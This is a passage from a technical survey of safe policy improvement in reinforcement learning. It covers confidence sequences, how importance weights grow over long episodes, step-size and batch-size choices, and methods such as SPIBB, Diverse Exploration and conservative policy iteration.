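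Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, construct one by splitting the trajectories into stretches, each twice as long as the one before. A single straight-line boundary covers all the looks within a stretch, and the failure budget is divided among the stretches instead of the looks. Ten thousand trajectories make only about 14 stretches. Since the number of stretches grows like ln t, and a union bound costs the logarithm of the number of shares, the price of continuous looking grows like ln ln t. For returns between 0 and 1, their bound gives a margin of

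0.85 × √( (ln ln(2t) + 0.72 ln(5.2/δ)) / t )

They call this the stitched bound and recommend it only where a simple formula is essential. For practical use they prefer a mixture bound, which averages over many possible boundaries and which the user can tune to be tightest near a chosen sample size. Its two-sided version has the margin

(1/t) × √( (v + ρ) ln((v + ρ) / (α²ρ)) )

with v = t/4 for returns between 0 and 1, and α as the allowed failure probability. The one-sided version is nearly the same with α = 2δ. The table compares both with a single planned look, at δ = 0.05. The mixture is tuned for 10,000 trajectories, which makes ρ about 377.

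| Trajectories | One planned look | Every look, stitched | Every look, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.122 | 0.190 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 0.0387 | 0.0623 | 0.057 |
| 10,000 | 0.0122 | 0.0202 | 0.014 |
| 100,000 | 0.0039 | 0.0065 | 0.0047 |

The stitched margin is 1.56 times the single-look margin at 100 trajectories and 1.68 times at 100,000. The mixture margin is only about 13% wider than the single-look margin at the size it is tuned for, but three and a half times as wide at 100 trajectories. An operator who cannot guess when the candidate might pass does better with a less sharply tuned bound. Howard and colleagues point out that few experiments run a hundred times longer than the earliest point at which they could end, so a rough guess of the timing is usually enough.

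A confidence sequence does not always give the smallest margin for repeated looks. With a hundred looks planned in advance, dividing the error probability equally among them gave a margin of 0.0195 at 10,000 trajectories, slightly less than the stitched bound's 0.0202. The mixture bound gives a smaller margin than either. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) compares robot policies, where each trial is expensive, and its method asks the user to set a maximum number of trials in advance. The user can't continue testing indefinitely, but the method makes better use of a small number of trials.

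#### Using the observed variance

Howard and colleagues also give a confidence sequence whose width depends on the observed variance, and on the advertising site this dependence matters more than the number of looks. Suppose clicks are independent and a candidate doubles the current click rate from 0.0038 to 0.0076. After 10,000 directly measured trajectories, the sequence's 95% margin is about 0.0022, against 0.0122 for a single look with Hoeffding's inequality. Subtracting the smaller margin from the candidate's click rate leaves about 0.0054, well above the baseline of 0.0038. Hoeffding's inequality needed over 100,000 trajectories to put the lower bound above the baseline, even with a single look.

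For weighted returns, Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, describe the calculation as a series of bets. To test whether a candidate's performance is as low as some value v, a sceptic starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that it is higher. In the simplest version, each weighted return X multiplies her wealth by

1 + λ(X − v)

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen from earlier data only. If the performance really is v, the bets are fair and her expected wealth stays at 1. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that her wealth *ever* reaches 1/δ to at most δ. The operator can therefore rule out v the first time this happens, however many times he has looked.

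With v = 0.2 and λ = 1, a weighted return of 0 reduces her wealth by a fifth, while a return of 0.5 raises it by 30%. At δ = 0.05, she needs a wealth of 20. If the candidate gets a hundredth of the budget, she needs 2,000. When the bets go well, her wealth grows exponentially, so reaching 2,000 takes about two and a half times as much data as reaching 20. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same ratio.

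The bets also work without a cap on the weights. Weighted returns are never negative, so if λ is less than 1/v, no single return can wipe out her wealth, and a very large one can only increase it. Waudby-Smith and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a trial that gives a new treatment to one patient in five, but to only one in a thousand in a small high-risk group. Most weights for the new treatment are 5, but the largest is 1,000. A bound based on the largest possible weight would be very wide, even though such weights hardly ever occur. Bounds based on the observed variance are much narrower.

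Karampatziakis and colleagues use their confidence sequence for what they call *gated deployment*. The current policy keeps running, and the system uses its data to update a bound on the difference between the two policies after every new data point. The candidate takes over once the bound shows that it is better. In their experiment, the policies were two classifiers of handwritten digits that earned a reward of 1 for a correct label. The candidate was better by about 0.17. Gated deployment needed 657 samples to establish this at a failure probability of 0.01, on average over five runs. A direct comparison, with half the samples going to each policy, needed 440. Gated deployment thus took about 50% more samples, but it would never have served users with a poor candidate, while the direct comparison would have served 220 users with one before the operator found out.

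One easy success on digits does not show how the method behaves on 20-step trajectories, where the weights are multiplied together. The saving from looking continuously should carry over, but the ratio of 657 to 440 may not.

*Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) introduces approximate confidence sequences based on the same large-sample reasoning as the t-test. Their width also depends on the variance. Like the t-test, they would make a policy-improvement algorithm what Thomas and colleagues call "semi-safe".

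### New candidates need their own share

A 95% confidence sequence keeps the total risk of passing a single bad candidate to at most 5%, even over ten thousand looks. This guarantee covers only that candidate. Testing a hundred bad candidates at 0.05 each could produce five false passes on average.

Molitor (2026), in *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification*, puts both costs into one formula. He starts with a fixed list of k policies, gives each a confidence sequence at δ/k, and drops a policy when its upper bound falls below another policy's lower bound. If the weights stay under control, the width of each sequence shrinks in proportion to

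√( (ln ln t + ln k) / t )

In the stitched bound for returns between 0 and 1, the numerator grows with the double logarithm of the number of looks and the single logarithm of the number of candidates. Going from a thousand looks to a million adds about 0.65 to the numerator, less than the 0.79 added by going from one candidate to three.

Still, the margin grows slowly, because it depends on the number of candidates only through a logarithm. At 10,000 trajectories, dividing the budget among a hundred candidates widens the stitched margin from 0.0202 to 0.0254. That margin covers every look at every candidate, whereas a hundred fresh batches of 100 gave a margin of 0.195 for one look at each. The comparison is somewhat idealised, because scoring a hundred policies on the same 10,000 trajectories requires importance weights, which would widen the margins.

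The main difficulty is usually the gap between candidates. Molitor shows that the data needed to single out the best policy grow in proportion to

( ln k + ln ln(1/Δ) ) / Δ²

where Δ is the gap between the best policy and the runner-up. A longer list adds only its logarithm, but halving the gap roughly quadruples the data. An operator who only needs *some* policy above the baseline, as Daedalus does, does not have to separate the two best ones and can avoid most of this cost.

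Daedalus also has no fixed list, and so no k to divide by, because it searches a continuous range of policies. But the search uses only training data, so only the candidates that reach a safety test need a share of the budget.

An operator who does not know how many candidates there will be can give the jth candidate a share of δ/(j(j + 1)), the same shrinking series that Dejavu uses between acceptances. Compared with an equal division among a hundred tests, the first candidate's Hoeffding margin would be 30% narrower and the hundredth's 27% wider. The operator can therefore leave the number of tests open without widening the later margins much, and the early tests, when data are scarcest, get narrower margins.

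The operator can also start testing one candidate before finishing with another. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) gives each candidate setting its own *e-process*, a running score of the evidence that the setting is acceptable, much like the sceptic's wealth. Each test of a setting multiplies its score by a new factor. The score doesn't change while the operator tests other settings, so the operator can return to a promising candidate later without losing the evidence already gathered. But each candidate still has to reach a threshold that accounts for the number of candidates.

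### When accumulated data stay valid

The savings from accumulating data depend on old data remaining usable. Old data remain usable after the site changes its policy, even though the new policy was chosen in light of earlier results. Karampatziakis and colleagues assume that a single unchanging policy gathered all the data, but Waudby-Smith and colleagues show that this assumption is unnecessary. The policy can change after every observation, and can depend on everything observed so far, without widening the bound. Each weight uses the probabilities of the policy in force at the time.

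Their proof does require several other conditions:

- The candidate must be fixed before the data that score it. The bets, and any model used to predict rewards, can change as data arrive, but only in response to earlier data.
- The policy in use must give some probability to every action the candidate might take. A rule that always picks the single most promising action fails this condition, because the weights for the other actions are undefined. The weights need no common upper limit, though, and the operator need not know the largest one.
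- The operator must know the probabilities with which the system actually chose its actions.
- The candidate's expected reward must stay constant over time, if the bound is to describe a single level of performance.

The proof covers problems with one decision per visitor. The betting argument should extend to whole trajectories, because a trajectory's weighted return is also nonnegative and its expected value is the candidate's performance.

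Once Daedalus2 has accepted a policy, it violates the condition on the candidate, because it scores new candidates with old test data that helped to shape them. Changing the policy would not cause a problem by itself.

An operator who wants to keep accumulating evidence after accepting a candidate has two sound options. One is to fix a list of candidates at the start, as Molitor does, so that every trajectory counts towards every candidate. The other is to start a new confidence sequence for each new candidate. The system can use all the old data to choose the candidate, but the test can count only data that arrive after the candidate is fixed.

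*Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026) follows a similar rule when it scores learned policies on later samples. Its estimator can also use a different policy for each sample, so data keep accumulating while the policy changes. But this also requires the policies' expected shortfall from the best one to shrink faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. Relying on that condition in a safety test would amount to assuming in advance that learning goes well.

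The requirement that performance stay constant is often the hardest to meet. Waudby-Smith and colleagues also have confidence sequences that remain valid when rewards drift, but these bound the candidate's *average* performance over the whole period. If click rates fell in the tenth month, a good average over ten months would be weak evidence about the eleventh. Accumulated data then give a narrow margin around past average performance, not current performance, and an operator may have to discard old trajectories and accept the wider margin of a smaller batch.

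## How large a change to propose

A small policy change is easier to evaluate from old trajectories than a large one, but its gain may be too small to detect, and reaching the same performance takes more tests.

### How importance weights grow over an episode

A candidate policy far from the old one is hard to evaluate because its importance weights are widely spread, even though their average is always 1. The usual measure of this spread is the *second moment* M, the average squared weight under the old policy, which is 1 for identical policies and grows as they move apart.

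Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, use M to convert old data into an *effective sample size*: n trajectories from the old policy are worth roughly n/M trajectories from the candidate itself. They also derive a lower bound that needs no cap on the weights. For returns between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

performance ≥ (average weighted return) − √( (1 − δ)M / δn )

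To keep the same margin, an operator who doubles M must double the data.

*Truncating Trajectories in Monte Carlo Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces the growth of M along a trajectory. Each further decision multiplies it by the average squared ratio of the new to the old action probability. If the candidate makes the same change in every state, then after T decisions

M = ( Σₐ π′(a)² / π(a) )ᵀ

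On the advertising site, with its 20 decisions per trajectory, raising the probability of one class from 0.5 to 0.6 gives M = 1.04²⁰, or about 2.2. Raising it to 0.75 gives 87, and raising it to 1 gives more than a million. With continuous actions, M can be infinite if the candidate spreads its actions much more widely than the old policy did.

*Deep SPI* (2025) limits how small or large the ratio between new and old action probabilities can be, and proves that a suitable series of updates within such limits improves the policy and converges when there are finitely many states and actions. For a safety test on whole trajectories, the limit has to tighten as episodes get longer, because a trajectory's weight is the product of the ratios at each step. If no single ratio may exceed 1.2, a 20-step trajectory can have a weight as high as 38. With a limit of 1.1, the largest possible weight is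 6.7.

### One large step or several small ones

In our own example, an episode has ten decisions, each between a good and a bad action. The return is the share of good actions chosen, so a policy's performance equals its probability of picking the good action. The first policy picks it with probability 0.5, and the operator wants to raise that probability to 1.

If the whole change is made in a single step, M is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The old policy picks the good action ten times in a row in only one trajectory out of 1,024 on average. That trajectory gets a weight of 1,024, and all the others get 0. After a thousand trajectories, there is still a 38% chance that none of them contains ten good actions, in which case the operator would estimate a perfect policy's performance as zero.

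If the operator goes to 0.75 first and then to 1, M is only 9.3 for the first step and 17.8 for the second. But the first candidate gains only half as much, and each of the two tests gets half of the failure budget. To weigh these effects against each other, take the data needed for one of k tests as proportional to

M × ln(k/0.05) / gap²

where the gap is the candidate's lead over the baseline. The logarithm is the price of dividing a budget of 0.05, as in the previous section. The table counts the total in multiples of the data needed to certify the perfect policy by running it directly, in one test with the whole budget.

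| Equal steps | Second moment at each step | Data, fixed baseline | Data, rising baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 9.3, 17.8 | 68 | 133 |
| 3 | 2.9, 3.2, 6.2 | 54 | 151 |
| 4 | 1.8, 1.9, 2.2, 3.8 | 65 | 229 |

Splitting the change in two cuts the data needed by a factor of 15 with a fixed baseline and nearly 8 with a rising one. Splitting it further gains little, and the best number of steps is three with a fixed baseline and two with a rising one.

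Thomas and colleagues mention that the user could raise the baseline at each round, to an estimate of the best or the latest policy's performance. The last of three candidates would then lead the baseline by only about 0.17, instead of 0.5 with a fixed baseline, so certifying it would take nine times as much data. In return, the tests would guard against declines that a fixed baseline allows, such as a fall from 0.83 to 0.6.

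The example is simplified in several ways. It uses fresh data for each step, takes the baseline as known, ignores the variance of the returns and assumes that every test passes the first time. Other assumptions shift the best number of steps a little:

- With the exact variance of the weighted returns and the t-test's margins, it is four for a fixed baseline and three for a rising one.
- With the bound of Metelli and colleagues, it is two in both cases, because there the data needed grow almost in proportion to the number of tests.
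- With twenty decisions per episode and the original formula, it is four for both baselines. The cost is then 134 with a fixed baseline and 618 with a rising one, compared with over a million for a single step.

In every version, an intermediate number of steps works better than one large step or many tiny ones, and the best step size is smaller when episodes are longer.

An operator with a rising baseline can save some data by estimating the difference between the two policies directly, multiplying each return by the weight minus 1. For a small step, that factor is close to zero, so most of the chance variation in the returns cancels out. In the example, the data needed for three steps falls from 151 to about 115, slightly less than for two.

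Large steps also make accumulated data less useful. When the operator tests the perfect policy after the intermediate step to 0.75, each trajectory from the 0.75 policy is as informative as about 58 from the first policy. Pooling the two sets can even make the estimate worse. If they are the same size and the operator takes a plain average of all the weighted returns, the true standard error is nearly four times that from the newer set alone. The savings from accumulation in the previous section therefore depend on keeping successive policies close together or giving the older data less influence.

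### Mixing the new policy with the old

A simple way to limit the step is to mix the two policies. Thomas and colleagues define a mixed policy as

απ(a | s) + (1 − α)π₀(a | s)

where π₀ is the initial policy and π is whatever policy the search proposes. At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = 1 there is no limit. If π₀ picks an action with probability 0.4 and α is 0.5, the mixed policy must pick it with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7.

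Mixing reduces the spread of the weights faster than it reduces the gain. Suppose π₀ gathered the data and one decision under π multiplies M by 1 + c. Under the mixed policy, the same decision multiplies it by only 1 + α²c. In the ten-decision example, the gain falls in proportion to α, and the data needed for the first step are proportional to

(1 + α²)ᵀ / α²

Certifying a first step takes the least data at α = 1/√(T − 1), where T is the number of decisions. This is a third for ten decisions, 0.23 for twenty and a tenth for 101. On a site with 20 decisions per visitor, that step would raise the probability of the good action from 0.5 to about 0.61. A shorter step needs more data because its gain is smaller, and a longer one because its weights vary more.

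In practice nobody knows the gain in advance, so Thomas and colleagues choose α by cross-validation. They divide the training data into up to 20 parts. For each α, they search for a policy on all parts but one, score it on the part left out, and repeat for every part. They then use the α with the best average score to limit a final search on all the training data. On Mountain Car with the capped inequality, this reduced the data needed for a safe improvement from 900 trajectories to 400.

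In the experiments of Thomas and colleagues, keeping the limit after the first accepted update brought little improvement, possibly because the mixture always uses the *initial* policy. After several updates, a different policy gathers the data, so staying close to the initial policy no longer keeps the weights small.

Mixing also helps a system that continues to learn. As long as α is below 1, the new policy can still take every action the old one could, so its trajectories can be used to evaluate a wide range of later candidates. In the ten-decision example, the final step to 1 removes the bad action, and from then on the system gathers no evidence about any policy that uses it. Thomas and colleagues saw no instability when their policies approached this extreme, but they tested only on problems that did not change over time.

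### Letting the data set the step

Even without mixing, the search in Daedalus limits the step. Distant candidates have wide predicted margins, so the search rejects them until enough data have arrived. In the ten-decision example, with the t-test at δ = 0.05 and the baseline fixed at 0.5, a candidate has an even chance of passing with about

- 100 test trajectories if it picks the good action with probability 0.6
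- 310 if the probability is 0.75
- 2,300 if it is 0.9
- 11,000 if it is 1.

No candidate has an even chance of passing with fewer than 100 test trajectories, because steps much shorter than 0.1 also need more data. A search with accurate predictions would therefore start with a small step and lengthen it as more data came in.

Predictions from the training set are least accurate at the start. That set is only a quarter the size of the test set and may be missing the rare trajectories with very large weights. When they are missing, the weights seem to vary less than they do, and the search proposes too large a step. Mixing is useful early because it does not rely on the training-set estimate alone.

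Metelli and colleagues build the step limit into the search. Their algorithm maximises the average weighted return minus a penalty proportional to √(M/n), so it can change the policy more when it has more data. Without a penalty, they explain, a sufficiently free search would put as much probability as possible on the trajectory with the highest observed return. The widely used algorithms TRPO and PPO also keep each new policy near the last one, but Metelli and colleagues point out that the objectives of TRPO and PPO do not explicitly account for the uncertainty that the weights add. Metelli and colleagues' algorithm uses its lower bound only to guide the search and deploys the result without testing it on separate data, so it has no guarantee like that of Daedalus.

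*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) applies a similar idea to best-of-N policies, where N sets the size of the change. A best-of-N policy draws N outputs from the existing policy and keeps the one with the highest score. At N = 1 it is the existing policy. A larger N moves it further away, though no output can become more than N times as likely as before. The method computes lower bounds on the improvement that hold simultaneously for a fixed list of values of N, then picks the N with the highest bound. If no bound is positive, it stays at N = 1. With limited data, it may pick a smaller N than a rule that uses the highest estimated improvement. Its no-harm guarantee is asymptotic, so it holds only approximately for any actual sample.

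### Changing actions only where data are plentiful

A limit on the whole policy applies equally to every situation, even though the data may cover some thoroughly and others hardly at all. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, set the limit separately for each state and action. Their method, SPIBB, counts how often each action occurs in each state in the data. If the count is below a threshold N∧, the new policy keeps the old policy's probability for that action. All the remaining probability goes to the action that looks best among those with enough data.

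Suppose the old policy chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the third has too few observations. SPIBB leaves the third at 0.2 and gives 0.8 to the better of the other two. The step can be very large in a state with many observations and zero in a state with few.

SPIBB estimates a model of the environment from the counts and does not need importance weights. Laroche and colleagues cite a proof that the data needed by methods based on importance weights grow exponentially with the length of the task. SPIBB instead guarantees, with probability 1 − δ, that the new policy is worse than the old one by at most

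(4V / (1 − γ)) × √( (2/N∧) × ln( 2SA × 2ˢ / δ ) ) − (estimated gain)

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, V is the largest possible return, and γ is the discount factor, the rate at which later rewards lose value. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) serves as the length of the task. The permitted loss grows in proportion to it, so holding the loss constant takes data that grow only with its square. But the number of states now matters as well, and in a problem like the advertising site, where 31 numbers describe each visitor, exact counts are of little use.

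The guarantee is also very loose. One test problem of Laroche and colleagues is a grid with 25 states, four actions, γ = 0.95 and a largest return of 1. With δ = 0.05 and the threshold of 20 that they use there, the formula permits a loss of about 128 minus the estimated gain. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the guarantee needs a lot of data for every state and action, and that users typically set the threshold by hand. According to *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025), an operator who wants the guarantee can fix the permitted loss and δ, then find the required threshold by binary search.

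The case for SPIBB therefore rests mainly on experiments. Laroche and colleagues repeated each one 100,000 times and averaged the worst 1% of runs. On the grid, a variant of SPIBB stayed above the old policy even by this measure, while ordinary learning from the same data sometimes produced catastrophic policies. Some actions occurred only once or twice even in large data sets, and ordinary learning overestimated those that happened to turn out well. On random problems with 50 states, SPIBB was too cautious when the old policy was bad and data were scarce. When the old policy was already very good, only the SPIBB methods remained safe in the worst 1% of runs. A system with a rising baseline moves closer to having a very good old policy as it improves.

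The variant that did best can reduce the probability of a rarely seen action but never increase it, and it has no safety guarantee. Laroche and colleagues warn that it may be less suitable when learning continues over several batches, because exploring such actions further might help.

#### Softer limits and decision points

A count threshold is abrupt. If it is set at 20, an action's probability is frozen at 19 observations but can change freely after one more. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) describes a softer version, in which each action's change in probability is multiplied by the uncertainty of its estimate, and the total for each state can't exceed a limit ε. If two actions both have an uncertainty of 0.2 and ε is 0.1, the policy can shift up to 0.25 of probability from one to the other. Halving both uncertainties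 doubles the permitted shift. The proven guarantee is weaker than SPIBB's, but in earlier experiments summarised in the paper, the softer limit safely found better policies.

SPIBB also needs the old policy's probabilities, which may be unknown if the old policy is a group of doctors. Simão and colleagues estimate the probabilities from the data and report little loss of performance. Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, found that the worst runs got clearly worse when they did the same on their own grid, so the loss of performance seems to depend on the problem.

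Sharma and colleagues propose a method that can do without these probabilities during training. It changes the decision in a state only if some action there has at least N∧ observations *and* an estimated value no lower than the old policy's average. States with such an action are *decision points*. Everywhere else, the method defers to the old policy. With probability 1 − δ, the loss is at most

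(V / (1 − γ)) × √( ln(C/δ) / N∧ )

where C is the number of state-action pairs with at least N∧ observations. States the data hardly cover no longer loosen the bound. Applied to the 25-state grid above, with all 100 pairs counted and a threshold of 20, the formula permits a loss of about 12. That is a tenth of the SPIBB figure before the estimated gain, but still far more than the largest possible return.

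On records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure, the method deferred to the doctors more than 95% of the time. It was the only method tested whose estimated performance was higher than theirs. This estimate comes from past records, since nobody used the policy to treat patients. For continuous measurements such as these, the method looks only one decision ahead. A doctor can review its short list of proposed changes, which would be hard with a policy that differs from the doctors' decisions everywhere.

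Local limits would also help a safety test based on importance weights, because every unchanged decision has a ratio of 1. If a candidate raises the probability of one decision out of twenty from 0.5 to 1, M is 2, whereas the same change to all twenty makes M over a million. An operator could therefore use SPIBB or decision points to propose a candidate and rely on a separate test for the guarantee.

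*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) describes a method that abstains where it is unsure, uses the baseline policy in those cases, and accepts the result only if a lower bound on its improvement, calculated on separate data, supports it. On synthetic data, the method kept the rate of false acceptances at or below 5% over more than 2,000 repetitions. The test covered only one round, so it does not show how abstaining affects later rounds, when the system may still lack data on the actions it left alone.

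### Deploying several policies at once

Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018), in *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement*, argue that deploying a single policy also slows the system down. Candidates close to the policy in use have the narrowest margins, so they are the most likely to pass the test. The next batch then comes from a similar policy, and candidates close to that policy are again the most likely to pass. The system keeps returning to the same region even if better policies exist elsewhere.

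Their method, Diverse Exploration, deploys every candidate that passes and divides the next batch evenly among them. Suppose that weighted returns for candidate A have a variance of 1 under one deployed policy and 9 under another, and that these variances are reversed for candidate B. Deploying only one of the policies makes one candidate easy to certify and the other hard. If each policy gathers half the data, the variance is 5 for both candidates. Cohen and colleagues prove that an even split leaves the average variance across candidates unchanged, and that it minimises the worst-case distance from the split that would make the variances most equal. Diversity thus gives distant candidates a better chance of passing, but it does not make testing more efficient on average.

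Each round works as follows:

1. Run the deployed policies for 40 trajectories in total, and add a fifth to the training set and the rest to the test set.
2. Use a t-test on the returns in the test set to set the baseline.
3. Train one candidate on all the training data and several others on random resamples of it.
4. Test every candidate, and deploy all that pass. If none passes, keep the current policies.

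The baseline rises but lags behind the current policy's performance, because the test set keeps trajectories from all earlier rounds and the baseline is a lower bound on the *average* performance of past policies. If three rounds of equal size had performed at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the baseline would be somewhat below 0.4. A candidate at 0.42 would count as safe, although it is worse than the current policy. This baseline is easier to meet than the rising baseline in our example.

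Cohen and colleagues use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to correct for testing several candidates at once. It limits the expected share of bad policies among those that pass, which is a weaker guarantee than limiting the chance that any bad policy passes. Their method also has no lifetime failure budget, and it may be biased in the same way as Daedalus2 because it reuses old test data.

They compared the method with a version that trains and deploys one candidate per round, which closely resembles Daedalus2 with the same rising baseline. On a 4 × 4 grid with an extra diagonal move, over 50 runs with δ = 0.05:

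| | One policy | Diverse Exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Average rounds to confirm an optimal policy | 22 | 16 |
| Runs that never confirmed one | 5 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Final average return | 0.65 | 0.73 |

Running six fewer rounds saves 240 trajectories. Cohen and colleagues do not specify how they treated the five unsuccessful runs when calculating the average of 22, and if they left them out, the true difference is larger. Diverse Exploration also had a higher sum of average returns over all rounds, a measure that rewards early improvement. It led by 12% on this grid, 5% on Mountain Car and 3% on Acrobot, a task in which a two-link arm has to swing itself up. The observed rate of wrongly accepted policies was well below 5% throughout.

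Cohen and colleagues attribute the advantage to more varied data, and they measured greater variety in the states and actions visited. But Diverse Exploration also tests several candidates per round, while the other version tests one, so it has more chances to find a policy that passes. They did not run a version that tests several candidates but deploys only one, which would separate the two effects. They expect the benefit to shrink when good policies all resemble one another, as they may near the optimum.

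The experiments include some direct evidence on step size. Cohen and colleagues mix each candidate with an earlier policy, but their α is the weight on the *old* policy, the reverse of the 2015 definition. They set α to 0.3 on the grid and 0.9 on Mountain Car and Acrobot, so a candidate on those two tasks moves only a tenth of the way towards the newly learned policy. When they took longer steps on those tasks by lowering α, Diverse Exploration still beat the single-policy version but needed significantly more rounds. They explain that the learning method on these tasks, unlike the one on the grid, does not directly maximise the importance-weighted estimate.

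Najib, Depeweg and Swazinna (2024), in *Iterative Batch Reinforcement Learning via Safe Diversified Model-based Policy Search*, combine diversity with an explicit step limit. They train several policies in a learned model of the environment and reward them for visiting different states. They penalize an action only when it is too unlikely under the policies that gathered the data, and the new policies have more freedom where those earlier policies varied their actions more. In experiments that included an industrial control simulator, they report better exploration and performance, with no drop below the original policy's performance. However, they run no statistical test before deployment. All the policies gather data, but the reported performance is that of one policy trained without the diversity reward, so the results leave out the performance lost while the more exploratory policies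 are running.

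## Setting step size and batch size together

The loops described so far find a candidate and then use a safety test to decide whether to adopt it. Another family of methods has no separate test. These methods start from a lower bound on the improvement from an update, given the step size and the estimation error. They then choose the step size, and sometimes the batch size, that maximizes this guaranteed improvement.

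### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, introduced conservative policy iteration, the older method that Thomas compared with his own. It replaces the current policy π with a mixture

π_new = (1 − α)π + απ′

where π′ is a policy that usually picks better actions than π. Switching to π′ outright is risky, because it may choose badly in some states and may lead the system into states that π rarely visited.

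The gain depends on the *policy advantage* A of π′. In each state that π visits, compare the expected return from taking one action from π′ and then going back to π with the return from following π throughout. A is the average difference. With rewards and performance both between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ,

improvement ≥ (α / (1 − γ)) × (A − 2α / (1 − γ))

At each step, the mixture takes its action from π′ with probability α and otherwise from π. Until the first action from π′, the system visits the same states as under π, where an action from π′ gains A on average. After that, it may reach unfamiliar states where π′ does worse. The gain requires only one action from π′, so it is proportional to α, while the loss requires at least two, so it is proportional to α². If A is positive, a small enough α therefore always improves on π.

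The guaranteed improvement is largest at α = (1 − γ)A/4, where it equals A²/8. For γ = 0.95, or about 20 decisions, and A = 0.1, the step and the guaranteed improvement are both 0.00125. In the previous section's 20-decision example, the first step took the least data to certify at α = 0.23, which is almost 200 times as large. The step here is so small because the inequality has to hold in the worst possible environment.

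The user chooses ε, which sets how small an advantage is still worth pursuing. Each round then works as follows:

1. Search for a policy π′ with a large policy advantage.
2. Estimate this advantage to within ε/3, from a batch whose size was fixed before the run began.
3. If the estimate is below 2ε/3, stop.
4. Otherwise, subtract ε/3 from the estimate, use the result to set α, mix the policies and return to step 1.

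Every update improves performance by at least ε²/72, as long as the estimates are accurate. Since performance cannot exceed 1, there can be at most 72/ε² updates. Kakade and Langford apply the union bound to this number, so their δ covers the whole run and is already a lifetime failure budget. With a possible actions, Hoeffding's inequality then gives a batch of

(72a² / ε²) × ln( 144 / (δε²) )

trajectories. (Their appendix has 36 in place of the first 72, which does not follow from their own version of the inequality and would halve the batch.) For four actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 1.45 million trajectories per update, for up to 7,200 updates. If δ covered only one update, the batch would still be about 425,000. Extending the guarantee to the whole run multiplies the batch by only 3.4, because the number of updates appears inside the logarithm.

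#### What the data buy

Thomas quotes the method's data requirements in the form that theorists use. Finding π′ among a finite set Π of policies takes

m = O( (a²H² / ε²) × (log|Π| + log(1/δ)) )

time steps, where H is the length of the task. If Π is infinite, its VC dimension, a measure of how varied its policies are, takes the place of |Π|, and the factor a² disappears. Evaluating π′ takes a further

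n = O( (R² / ε²) × log( R² / (δε²) ) )

trajectories, where R is the largest reward. The O means that the formulas leave out constant factors, so an operator cannot read a batch size from them.

On Thomas's gridworld, a single update would need more than the 1,400 trajectories that his plots cover. The batch formula above supports this for any useful ε. Even at ε = 1, where the method would stop unless it found an enormous advantage, a problem with four actions needs about 9,200 trajectories per update.

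In return, as Thomas grants, conservative policy iteration guarantees that the policy will improve, while a safety test can reject candidates forever. The method also fixes the amount of data it needs in advance, so it can guarantee a near-optimal policy within a known number of episodes. In the example with ε = 0.1, the evaluations alone require about ten billion episodes.

Kakade and Langford assume that the system can restart from a chosen distribution of states, preferably one that covers the states widely, and they guarantee this improvement only for episodes that begin there. They note that an update cannot in general improve performance from both these starting states and the usual ones. On a website, an advertiser cannot place a visitor in a chosen state, and an update that improves average performance over hypothetical visitors may reduce it for the actual ones.

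The fixed batch also wastes data early on, because it has to be large enough to detect an advantage near ε even when the first updates have much larger advantages. The data needed to detect an advantage A are proportional to 1/A², so if an advantage of 0.5 is available at the first policy, a batch about 1/25 the size of the one needed for 0.1 is enough.

### Safe policy iteration

In *Safe Policy Iteration*, Pirotta, Restelli and colleagues (2013) present algorithms that search in each round for the policy with the highest lower bound on its improvement over the current one. They compared these algorithms with existing ones on Blackjack and on chain-walk problems, in which the system moves along a line of states.

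A small step helps here for a different reason from the one in the section on importance weights. *Safe Policy Iteration* (Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues, 2021, the longer journal version) explains that value estimates made under one policy remain useful for judging another as long as both lead to similar states, as similar policies do.

The bound compares each policy with the one before it, so the baseline rises with every update. If the bound holds with probability 1 − δ for a single update, a guarantee for the whole run requires dividing the allowed failure probability among the updates, as with safety tests. This increases the batch size by an amount that depends on the inequality used for the estimates. With Hoeffding's inequality, the increase grows only logarithmically with the number of updates.

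In large problems, the system has to approximate the values of states with a fitted function instead of storing them in a table. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), neither method has a version for this setting that guarantees improvement at each step. Approximation errors can cause bad updates even with unlimited data, so a larger batch does not solve the problem.

### Choosing the batch from the gradient

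Policy gradient methods describe a policy by numerical parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. The gradient g points in the direction in which performance rises fastest, and its length ‖g‖ is the rate of increase in that direction. Each update estimates the gradient from N trajectories, multiplies the estimate ĝ by a step size η, and adds the result to the parameters.

Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2017), in *Adaptive Batch Size for Safe Policy Gradients*, choose η and N together so that each update improves performance with high probability. Their analysis covered Gaussian policies, which draw continuous actions from a normal distribution. Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2019), in *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients*, extend it to a wider class that includes the softmax policies common for discrete actions. In this class, the gradient cannot change by more than L times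 the distance the parameters move. With an exact gradient, this gives

improvement ≥ η‖g‖² − (L/2)η²‖g‖²

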